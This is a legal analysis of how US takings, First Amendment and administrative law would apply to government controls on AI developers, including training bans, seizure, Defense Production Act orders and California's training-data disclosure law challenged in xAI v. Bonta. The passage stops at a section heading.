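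A regulation can also count as a taking if it leaves the owner with no economic use of the property. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two residential lots on the South Carolina coast, and a state law then stopped him from building on them. A trial court found that the law had made the lots worthless and awarded him about $1.2 million. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that the government must compensate an owner for such a total loss, unless ordinary property or nuisance law already prohibited the use. The rule is so narrow that it excludes even an owner who has lost 95% of the property's value, as the Court noted in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), citing a footnote in *Lucas*.

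Most regulations leave some value, and courts judge them under the looser test in the US Supreme Court's *Penn Central Transp. Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to put a 55-storey office block on top of it. The city's landmarks commission refused, calling the plan "nothing more than an aesthetic joke". The Court admitted that it had never found a "set formula" for such disputes and named three factors:

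- the economic impact on the owner;
- how far the rule interferes with "distinct investment-backed expectations", meaning what the owner could reasonably count on when it invested;
- the character of the government's action, since a physical invasion is more likely to be a taking than a general programme for the common good.

The company lost because it could still run the station as it always had and earn a reasonable return, and it could transfer some of its unused building rights to nearby sites. Owners seldom win under this test.

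### What an AI developer owns

Data centres give a developer its strongest property claim, because most takings law grew out of disputes over land and buildings. Chips are movable goods, so *Horne* protects them from seizure, but their owner has less protection against a rule that makes them useless. The *Lucas* majority wrote that owners of commercial goods ought to be aware that new regulation might make their property worthless. Judges have since disagreed about whether the total-loss rule covers anything besides land.

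Model weights are harder to classify. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that copyright requires a human author, whereas weights come out of a mathematical training process. Companies therefore protect weights mainly as trade secrets, which the Supreme Court has treated as property since 1984. If a government ordered a developer to delete a dangerous model, the developer could claim a total loss. The government's best answer would be *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), in which a Virginia official ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a disease fatal to apple trees. The state paid for the felling but not for the value of the standing trees, and a unanimous Court upheld the order. If a government could show that a model helps people make biological weapons, it would have a stronger reason for its order than Virginia had.

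Contracts are property too, but a company usually gets no compensation when a government action makes one impossible to perform. During the First World War, the US government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output of steel plate for a year. A customer, Omnia, lost a contract to buy some of that steel below the market price. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel and not the contract, so it owed Omnia nothing. If the government took over a data centre, cloud customers with cheap long-term contracts could likewise lose them without compensation.

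### Two Pennsylvania coal cases

The idea that a regulation can be a taking comes from a dispute over coal mining, *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922). The company had sold the surface of some land in 1878 but kept the right to remove the coal underneath, and the buyer had accepted the risk that the ground would sink. Pennsylvania later banned mining that would make houses subside. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Supreme Court, accepted that government "hardly could go on" if it had to pay whenever a law reduced the value of property. But he held that a regulation becomes a taking if it goes "too far", and that Pennsylvania's ban had done so.

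Sixty-five years later, the Court upheld a similar Pennsylvania law by five votes to four. In *Keystone Bituminous Coal Association v. DeBenedictis* (1987), coal companies challenged a 1966 act under which the state generally required them to leave in place half the coal beneath homes, public buildings and cemeteries. The companies had again bought out the surface owners' right to claim damages.

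The majority distinguished the cases partly by the laws' purposes. Holmes had seen the earlier law as a benefit to private homeowners who had sold their right to support, while the legislature had written the 1966 act to protect public safety, water supplies and the local tax base. The evidence of loss also differed. Holmes had assumed that the first law made mining certain coal commercially impracticable, but the companies in *Keystone* did not show that any mine had become unprofitable. They had to leave about 27 million tons in place, less than 2% of the coal in their mines.

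That percentage depends on what counts as the property. The majority compared the 27 million tons of coal with each company's mines as a whole. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, thought that the coal was separate property and that the state had taken all of it. An AI developer would likewise want the court to consider only what a rule forbids, such as its largest training runs, while the government would point to everything else the company could still do with its computers.

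### A two-year ban on large training runs

Suppose Congress bans training runs above a compute threshold for two years, and a developer owns a $10 billion cluster built for such runs. The company can still rent out the cluster or use it to run its existing models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a similar measure, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government might enforce by making companies use all their computing power for running models instead of training them.

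Suppose also that without the ban the cluster would earn $4 billion after running costs in its first year, then $3 billion, $2 billion and $1 billion as the chips age. For simplicity, these figures ignore interest and assume the chips are worth nothing after four years. The ban covers the first two years, when the cluster would otherwise earn $7 billion. The company's loss depends on how much the cluster can earn from other uses during the ban. Rents for computing capacity might fall sharply, since every large developer would have spare capacity at the same time.

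| Income during the ban | Loss | Share of the cluster's value |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of normal | $1.4 billion | 14% |
| 50% of normal | $3.5 billion | 35% |
| None | $7 billion | 70% |

The claim fails under *Lucas* even in the last row, because the cluster would still earn $3 billion after the ban. The company could reply that it has lost all of a narrower property, the right to do large training runs for two years. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of argument in *Tahoe-Sierra*. A planning agency had stopped virtually all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it planned how to keep soil and nutrients from clouding the water. Landowners argued that losing all use of their lots for that period automatically entitled them to compensation. Six justices disagreed. They said that it was circular to define the property by the restriction being challenged, and that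 land recovers its value when a ban ends. They also worried that officials who had to pay for every delay would rush their planning or abandon it.

Congress could give the same justification for pausing training while it worked out safety rules. But the US Supreme Court left open the possibility that some moratoria require compensation. The majority suggested that one lasting more than a year might deserve "special skepticism". The landowners had also given up any argument under *Penn Central*, so the Court never decided whether they could have won on that basis.

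The chips also differ from land in a way that helps the developer. The trial judge had heard that people around Lake Tahoe typically held a lot for 25 years before building a house on it, so 32 months was a short wait. In the example, the chips would lose 70% of their value in two years, whether or not anyone used them. Rehnquist's dissent would help the developer more. He compared a moratorium to a lease taken by the government, and noted that the United States had conceded it must pay for the leases it took during the Second World War. Two other justices joined him in 2002, but the Court that decided *Cedar Point* might be more sympathetic.

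The main dispute would be under *Penn Central*. The economic impact, a loss of 14% or even 35%, is modest by the standards of past cases. In *Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), the Court upheld zoning that had allegedly reduced the value of a company's land by three quarters. The strength of a company's claim about its expectations would depend largely on when it bought the chips and what it knew then. OpenAI would have some difficulty claiming surprise, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. The character of the action also favours the government, because a general safety rule leaves the owner in possession of the cluster. But a threshold that applied to only one company would look more like an attempt to make that company bear a burden for everyone else.

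The closest precedent is a wartime case over gold mines. In 1942, the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to more useful industries. The mine owners sought compensation, but the US Supreme Court ruled against them in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), partly because the government had never occupied or used the mines. The owners lost even though a gold mine has few other uses, whereas a developer could use idle chips for many other things.

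The government would therefore probably win if the cluster kept earning half its normal income. The developer would have a serious claim if the ban left the cluster idle, or if Congress kept renewing the ban until the chips were obsolete. The developer's claim would also be stronger if officials had urged it to build the cluster shortly before banning the cluster's main use.

### Seizure and nationalisation

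If the government took over the cluster, it would almost certainly have to pay. In 1943, a year after closing the gold mines, it seized coal mines to prevent a national strike and ran them for several months. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the US Supreme Court ruled that this was a taking and upheld an award for the operating losses caused by government control.

Even when the government pays for property it seizes, the president needs legal authority to seize it. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills before a strike could stop production. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Congress had not authorised the seizure, and in 1947 it had considered and rejected a similar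 power for labour disputes. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, now the standard guide to presidential power, said that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the act conflicts with what Congress wants.

A president who ordered soldiers into an AI company's data centres without a statute authorising it would face the same objection. The Defense Production Act of 1950 once let the president requisition property, though Truman's lawyers considered that process too slow for the steel crisis. Congress let the power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Selective Service Act, the law on military conscription, still gives the president a narrower power to take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for "articles or materials" for the armed forces. Whether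 a language model counts as an article or a material is an open question.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Title I of the Defense Production Act, the part most relevant to AI, lets the president direct what companies sell and to whom. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, divides these powers into two kinds. The first lets the government require a company to fill its orders first for a product the company already sells. Agencies use this power regularly, and few people doubt that it could apply to access to an AI model. The second lets the president make a company accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he considers necessary for national defence. Presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War.

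The main dispute is whether the second power covers products a company does not make. It became urgent in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's military contract ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Hegseth wanted those limits removed. The administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of the week, as Lawfare reported, so no court considered it.

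The government could argue that Claude without the contractual limits is the same product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that it doesn't sell Claude without those limits to anyone, and that a federal regulation normally lets companies reject orders for "an item not supplied". Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad language on allocation slightly favours the government. In Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, an expert named Dodge said that no government had used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make it produce something it considered unsafe.

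An order to retrain Claude without its safety training would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Anthropic could invoke the major questions doctrine, the rule that an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political weight. It could also argue that forced retraining is compelled speech.

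Neither kind of order would give the company much of a takings claim, since the government pays for what it buys. The Act also protects a company from damages if obeying an order makes it break another contract, so displaced customers could go uncompensated, as Omnia did.

Congress may narrow these powers. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Most of the Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted for the stopgap funding law enacted that month, moved the date to 11 December.

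### Why the remedy is usually money

Because the Constitution allows takings if the government pays, courts rarely block them. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court made it easier for owners to bring takings claims against local governments in federal court, but said that judges should not ordinarily block the government's action if the owner can get compensation afterwards. Large claims against the federal government go to the Court of Federal Claims, which in these cases can award money but cannot suspend a law. Preliminary injunctions are also hard to get because they require irreparable harm, and harm that money can repair does not qualify.

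A developer that wants to stop a measure therefore needs another argument. The steel companies won an injunction because Truman had no authority to seize their mills, and the Court doubted that they could recover damages for an unauthorised seizure. A court may also strike down a law that provides no way to compensate property owners. Musser reports that a federal appeals court struck down an entire Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients for this reason. He advises legislators to let AI companies take compensation claims to arbitration first. A court would then be less likely to strike down the whole law, and the dispute would be over how much compensation is owed.

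Compensation is normally the property's fair market value when the government took it, meaning what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. Courts measure what the owner lost, so a model's strategic value to the army does not by itself increase the amount owed. If the government copied a model's weights for military use and kept them secret, the developer could go on selling access, and its loss might be closer to a licence fee than to the value of the company. The government would owe far more if it took over the whole business. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Army had taken over an Omaha laundry for several years during the war, and the laundry's regular customers had gone elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that the owner was entitled to payment for the lost business as well as rent for the plant. An AI company could make the same claim if its customers moved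 to a rival during a temporary takeover.

Valuing a frontier developer would be contentious because investors pay mostly for models that the company has yet to build and for staff who could resign as soon as it was nationalised. The sums are uncertain but very large. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). That is more than twelve times the $30.4 billion that, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Defense Department requested for all its Defense Production Act work in the 2027 budget year.

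A bill of that size could deter even Congress from nationalising a developer. It would do less to deter a training ban, because courts would probably uphold one without requiring compensation. States have more to fear than the federal government, because they have smaller budgets and most must balance them. A state that loses can reduce what it owes by repealing its law, but under *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987) it must still pay compensation for the time the taking lasted. South Carolina eventually paid Lucas more than $1.5 million in a settlement that gave it his two lots, which it then sold for development.

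## Forced disclosure: speech and trade secrets

A disclosure law is one of the mildest forms of state control, because a developer that has to publish facts about its models can still build and sell them. But the developer can challenge the law under the Constitution both for compelling speech and for taking a trade secret. xAI made both claims in *xAI v. Bonta*, its suit over California's law on training data.

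### The Supreme Court's tests for compelled speech

The speech claim depends heavily on whether the required statement is commercial speech, which courts protect less than political or artistic speech. Advertising is the core example of commercial speech.

The usual test, a form of intermediate review, comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). To save energy, New York had banned electric utilities from running ads that encouraged people to use electricity. The Supreme Court held that a government may restrict truthful advertising of a lawful product only if it has a substantial interest, the restriction directly advances that interest, and the restriction goes no further than necessary. New York's ban failed the last requirement because it also stopped utilities from promoting equipment that would have saved energy.

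Courts are more willing to let governments require facts in an advertisement than suppress it. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that women injured by a contraceptive device would owe no legal fees if they lost. They might still have owed court costs, and Ohio disciplined him partly for leaving that out. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline because an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding facts about his own services. A government may therefore require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Several appeals courts have since accepted other purposes, such as public health.

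*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited *Zauderer*. California required licensed clinics for pregnant women, many of them run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Five justices held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. California could have advertised the services itself. The state also required unlicensed clinics to disclose in their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages, that they had no licence. This was a plain fact about the clinics, but the Court rejected the requirement as unjustified and too burdensome. The majority added that it was not questioning familiar health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

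A company that objects to a disclosure law will therefore argue that the required statement is not commercial speech, because strict review would then normally apply. If that fails, it will argue that the statement is controversial or the duty is burdensome, so that the government must meet the *Central Hudson* test instead of the *Zauderer* test.

### Facts and opinions in the Ninth Circuit

Many of the largest AI developers are based in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Musk's social media company challenged a California law that required large platforms to report to the state on how they moderate content. Platforms had to say whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories. The Ninth Circuit held that these definitions were opinions on contested political subjects, not commercial speech. It applied strict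 scrutiny and found that this part of the law would probably fail. The court suggested that California could have asked companies whether they moderated such categories without requiring them to define each one. The state later agreed not to enforce the provisions.

A year later, in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit treated drug-price reports differently. Oregon requires drug makers to report the costs, profits and other factors behind large price increases. The judges classed these reports as commercial speech because they contain economic information about particular products on sale. They ruled for Oregon without deciding whether *Central Hudson* or *Zauderer* applied.

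The Ninth Circuit did apply *Zauderer* in *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026). The ordinance in that case regulates when app companies may deactivate workers' accounts and requires the companies to tell workers their standards for doing so. The judges thought it mainly regulated conduct, but added that it would also survive as a regulation of commercial speech. A duty to tell people the rules of a service they use is therefore fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge, even though the company has to put those rules into words.

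The court gave its fullest explanation in a case about two California climate laws from 2023. SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. The first law covers about 1,971 companies and the second about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, and on 9 November 2026 a three-judge panel ruled partly in their favor, as Stempel (2026) reported in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*.

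| Duty | Review and likely result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Report emissions from the company's own operations (Scope 1) and from the energy it buys (Scope 2) | Intermediate; valid | Facts about the company that bear on investment |
| Report emissions of suppliers, customers and others in the value chain (Scope 3) | Strict; invalid | Other people's conduct, often known only from estimates |
| Publish a report on climate-related financial risk (SB 261) | Strict; invalid | Predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject |

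The majority compared Scope 1 and 2 reports to "product warnings in capital markets" (quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026), because high emissions may warn investors of lower returns. The companies did not have to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. Scope 3 reports were "insufficiently tethered" to a company's own operations and dealings with investors to count as commercial speech. Under SB 261, a company would have to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and say how climate change should influence its strategy.

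The distinction between a company's own conduct and other people's doesn't fully explain the ruling, because the court allowed California to require companies to disclose Scope 2 emissions, which usually come from power stations owned by someone else. A better explanation is that a company can calculate its Scope 2 emissions from its energy bills. For Scope 3, it would have to collect data from many suppliers or rely on industry averages, and the judges thought neither would be accurate enough to justify the burden, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

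The court also considered evidence of the laws' effects. It credited studies in which mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%, but California had no such evidence for Scope 3. The court rejected the state's argument that the laws would prevent misleading environmental claims, because the record did not show that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people. A legislature that wants AI developers to publish something should therefore collect evidence that publication changes what buyers or companies do.

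The ruling is preliminary, and the trial court must still decide whether SB 253 can remain in force without its Scope 3 duty. If it can't, the court will strike down the valid part too. A company that successfully challenges one required disclosure can therefore sometimes avoid the others as well.

### When publication takes a trade secret

The decision that made trade secrets property under the Fifth Amendment, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), was itself about disclosure. Monsanto made pesticides and had spent more than $23 million on the health, safety and environmental studies that it gave to the Environmental Protection Agency in order to sell them. The agency wanted to use those studies when it assessed rivals' products, and to release some of them to the public. The Supreme Court held that whether the agency had to pay depended on the promises in force when Monsanto handed the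 studies over:

- **Before 22 October 1972**, the pesticide statute said nothing about confidentiality. Monsanto was in a heavily regulated industry and could not reasonably expect the government to keep its data secret for ever, so there was no taking.
- **From then until 30 September 1978**, the statute let companies mark data as trade secrets and barred the agency from disclosing them or using them for a rival without consent. Monsanto had relied on an explicit guarantee, so breaking it could be a taking.
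- **After 30 September 1978**, an amended statute told companies how the agency would use and publish their data. Monsanto could submit the data and sell its pesticides or keep its secrets, and it chose to submit, so there was no taking.

Even for the middle period, the Court would not block the agency, because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards.

Secrets an AI developer creates after a disclosure law has passed are much harder to protect than older ones, because the developer knows the terms and can decide whether to do business on them. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, the 2015 case on raisin growers, limits that reasoning. The Court refused to treat permission to sell an ordinary product as a favour for which the government may demand property in return. It distinguished *Monsanto* on the ground that raisins are not dangerous pesticides but "a healthy snack". A developer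 will say that its chatbot is an ordinary product, like raisins. A government can answer that a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon is more like a pesticide, but that answer fits a law about dangerous capabilities much better than one about the contents of a training set.

Tobacco companies won on the property argument in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), before the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England. Massachusetts had ordered them to list each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and allowed the state health department to publish the lists if it thought publication could reduce health risks. The companies had spent heavily on their recipes and on keeping them secret, and federal law already required them to report some ingredient information but treated it as confidential. The lead opinion weighed the *Penn Central* factors and found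 a taking. It reasoned that a state wanting to destroy valuable trade secrets should have to show more than a possible benefit, and that permission to sell cigarettes in Massachusetts was not a special benefit like the one in *Monsanto*.

The court let an injunction stand because Massachusetts had provided no way to compensate the tobacco companies. A court also cannot make a published recipe secret again. A trade secret claim therefore gives a developer a better chance of stopping a law in advance than a claim over idle chips would. But the judges who ruled for the tobacco companies did not agree on their reasons, and courts outside New England need not follow them. The Ninth Circuit did not follow them in *Stolfi*, and it also rejected the drug makers' general claim that Oregon's law takes their trade secrets.

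### *xAI v. Bonta*

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers that make generative AI available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop each system. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number and types of data points, any copyrighted material or personal information, any purchases or licences, the dates of collection and any use of synthetic (machine-generated) data. The law covers models released since 2022, even those no longer in regular use, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. It exempts some models used only for cybersecurity, aircraft or national defence, but has no exemption for trade secrets.

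xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company made three claims:

- The law takes its trade secrets without compensation. Developers compete to find good training data that their rivals lack, so a description of the data is "a roadmap" for those rivals.
- The law compels speech because of its content and viewpoint, so it must pass strict review. Even under a milder test it would fail, because consumers care how a model performs and not what went into it.
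- The law is too vague to satisfy due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because a developer cannot tell which systems and datasets it covers or how much detail is enough.

xAI's property claim was that the law was an automatic taking, like a seizure, or alternatively a taking under *Penn Central*. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) knew of no case in which anyone had won an automatic taking claim over a trade secret. He thought the main obstacle to both arguments was that the law requires only a "summary". A developer with a clever way of filtering data can disclose that it filters its data without revealing how. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries under the law, and Hattingh thought it would be highly unusual for information at that level of detail to be a trade secret.

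*Monsanto* fits xAI's position imperfectly. The company can point to state and federal trade secret laws that protected its information when it began work in 2023, before California's legislature had considered AB 2013. But those laws mainly forbid theft and misuse by others, and *Monsanto* required something closer to a promise by the government about its own conduct. For most of its data, xAI therefore resembles Monsanto before 1972, which hoped for secrecy but had no guarantee of it. Its claim is weaker still for anything it has developed since California's governor signed the law in September 2024. Its best argument concerns the models it released before then because, as Hattingh acknowledges, California cannot easily describe disclosure as a condition of entering its market when a company entered before the condition was announced.

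On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal trial court in Riverside, refused xAI a preliminary injunction. He accepted that xAI had standing to sue, because it had posted only a partial disclosure and was open to enforcement over the rest. But partial disclosure weakens a property claim, since whatever xAI has published is no longer secret.

The property claim failed at this stage because xAI had described its secrets too generally. Bernal objected to its "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). A company in xAI's position has to explain which fact is secret, what it is worth and why a summary would reveal it. This is awkward but possible, because courts often let companies file such details under seal. The ruling therefore still allows a developer with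 a specific secret and good evidence to claim that facts about its training data are trade secrets.

On free speech, Bernal thought the law probably regulates commercial speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his order at length. He reasoned that the summaries can help people choose between models. Someone who wants medical answers, for example, might want to know whether a model's training data includes medical data. xAI suspected California of trying to influence Grok's opinions by exposing the data behind them, but Bernal found nothing in the law's text to support this. The complaint about biased data that xAI had quoted came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator.

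Bernal then had to choose a test, and the parties' positions were the reverse of what one would expect. xAI argued that if the speech was commercial, *Zauderer* should apply, although that test is normally easier for a government to meet. Bernal was inclined to think that AB 2013 would meet *Zauderer*'s conditions, but the Supreme Court has seldom used that test outside cases of misleading advertising. He therefore applied *Central Hudson*, a stricter standard that California now has to meet.

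Under that standard, Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the summaries. But he thought later evidence might show that the summaries were of little use for important decisions, or that the law required more than it needed to. xAI had therefore shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but not the likelihood that a preliminary injunction requires. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, stresses that all of xAI's claims remain open.

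The vagueness claim did not persuade Bernal either. He noted that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint, and that the law follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a precise list of topics. xAI also asked whether a developer must describe the data behind systems it licenses from others. Bernal declined to answer because xAI was challenging the law only as applied to itself and had not alleged that it had any such systems.

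xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November 2026, nine days after its climate ruling. California had told the court in writing that AB 2013 serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The climate ruling helps the state on most of the twelve topics. The size of a dataset, the dates of collection and whether the developer paid for the data are facts about its own past conduct, much like emissions from its own chimneys. It helps less on the question of whether a dataset contains copyrighted, trademarked or patented material. The answer depends on other people's rights, which a developer that has collected billions of web pages cannot check one by one. Still, the law seems to require only a general answer, and for a large collection of web pages that answer is almost certainly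 yes. A developer may dislike giving it mainly because copyright owners are suing the industry.

California's evidence may be a bigger problem for the state than its choice of topics. For emissions reporting, it could cite studies of the effects, because other governments had required such reports for years. Summaries of training data are new, and Bernal doubted that "consumer curiosity" alone was reason enough to require them. Hattingh suggests better reasons: researchers could use the summaries to look for signs that someone has planted harmful data in a training set, or that a model scored well on a test because its training data contained the answers. Both uses would help the public even if ordinary users never read a summary. But they are harder to connect with a purchase, and such connections were largely why the judges treated disclosures as commercial speech.

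### Laws that let developers redact

Two laws on catastrophic risk largely avoid the property claim. California's SB 53, which also took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce the risk that their models contribute to disasters, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A developer may remove whatever is necessary from these documents to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years.

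New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, likewise requires large developers to publish their safety plans and lets them redact trade secrets. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also let the state's attorney general see the plans almost unredacted on request. Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law.

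xAI evidently found such a duty easier to accept. Its motion against AB 2013 cites the company's own frontier AI framework, dated 30 December 2025, the day after it sued. That may be because much of what SB 53 requires resembles the safety policies that frontier developers were already publishing voluntarily.

The objection to these exemptions is that they let a company withhold what outsiders most need to know. Suppose a developer reports that its model passed a test of whether it would help with biological weapons, but redacts the description of the test. A reader cannot tell whether the company is protecting a clever method or hiding a superficial one. The developer makes the first decision about what is secret, and nobody outside the company routinely reviews that decision. Hattingh also thinks exempting trade secrets creates new problems.

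On paper the exemption is narrower than the objection suggests. Information is a trade secret only if it is valuable because competitors don't know it. A poor test result may embarrass a developer, but a rival can seldom make money from it, so the developer would struggle to justify removing it. SB 53 also requires the developer to keep the full text, so an official who suspects abuse can ask for it later. Developers could more easily justify removing their methods, since a rival could copy them. The public should therefore lose little information about results but a good deal about how the developer obtained them. Without access to the methods, however, nobody can judge how much weight the results deserve. Full, confidential reports to a regulator could fill some of that gap.

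A state that drops the exemption takes a real legal risk. Safety tests can be expensive to design and are often kept secret, so a developer could describe its loss much more precisely than xAI did. The state would have a stronger reason for disclosure than Massachusetts had when it demanded cigarette recipes, because it would be trying to prevent mass deaths. But it would still have to explain why publishing the whole method would help, when publication might also show people how to evade the test.

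Redaction does not answer the speech claim, and on that claim the climate ruling threatens SB 53 more than AB 2013. A catastrophic risk assessment is a prediction about uncertain events, like the climate reports required by SB 261, which the Ninth Circuit blocked, and people disagree strongly about how dangerous AI is. A developer could argue that California is forcing it to take part in that debate on the state's terms.

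California would have three good answers. The assessments concern the developer's own product, so they resemble the safety warnings that the Supreme Court said in *NIFLA* it was not questioning. SB 53 also largely lets the developer choose its own methods and thresholds, and does not require it to agree that its models are dangerous. Even if strict review applied, preventing mass deaths would be a more compelling interest than informing investors. The state's case would be strongest for requiring facts, such as which tests a developer ran, what the results were and whether it followed its published framework. Its case would be weakest if it made developers estimate the probability of a catastrophe or explain what society ought to do about one.

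## Challenging an agency's power to regulate

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute. A developer can therefore sometimes defeat a federal rule by persuading a judge that no statute allows the rule or that the agency used its power badly, without having to show that the rule violates the Constitution. These arguments would not have helped xAI against California's training data law, because the legislature wrote the law's requirements itself.

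Congress usually sets a goal and leaves the details to an agency. The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, answers the important ones and issues a final rule, which binds companies much as a statute does. A company can challenge the rule's legal basis, the agency's reasoning or procedure, and the way the agency punishes violations.

### Four lines of attack

For forty years, under *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They can learn from the agency's view, especially if it is old and consistent, but they need not follow it. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to require "reasonable" precautions. The judge then decides the limits of that discretion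 and whether the agency acted reasonably within them.

The major questions doctrine makes the agency's task even harder when a decision has vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency relied on a rarely used section of a 1970 law, which required it to limit power plants' pollution according to the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had traditionally based its limits on how much cleaner each plant could run, but in 2015 it set limits that assumed utilities would replace coal power with gas, wind and solar. Six justices held that such an important change needed clear authorisation from Congress, not just a plausible reading of a vague phrase. Congress's repeated refusal to pass similar schemes also counted against the agency.

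Even an agency with clear authority has to explain its decisions. A court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which usually means that the agency ignored something important or gave reasons that do not fit the evidence. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Reagan administration had cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars, because manufacturers planned to fit belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court ruled against the government because it had not considered requiring airbags alone. Anthropic has made this kind of claim against the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. An agency that loses can often make the same decision again with better reasons, so this kind of claim tends to delay the decision.

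The newest kind of challenge is to an agency's power to impose fines without a jury trial. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, accused the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy of misleading investors. After one of its own judges heard the case, the agency fined Jarkesy and his firm $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that they had a right to a jury, because the fine was meant to punish and the charge resembled an ordinary claim of fraud. Agencies can still impose some penalties themselves for breaches of duties that Congress created, such as the workplace safety rules in *Atlas Roofing v. OSHRC* (1977). An agency would therefore probably need a jury to fine a developer for lying about its model's safety, but it would have a better argument for imposing the fine itself if the developer had filed a report late.

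### Fourteen years of net neutrality

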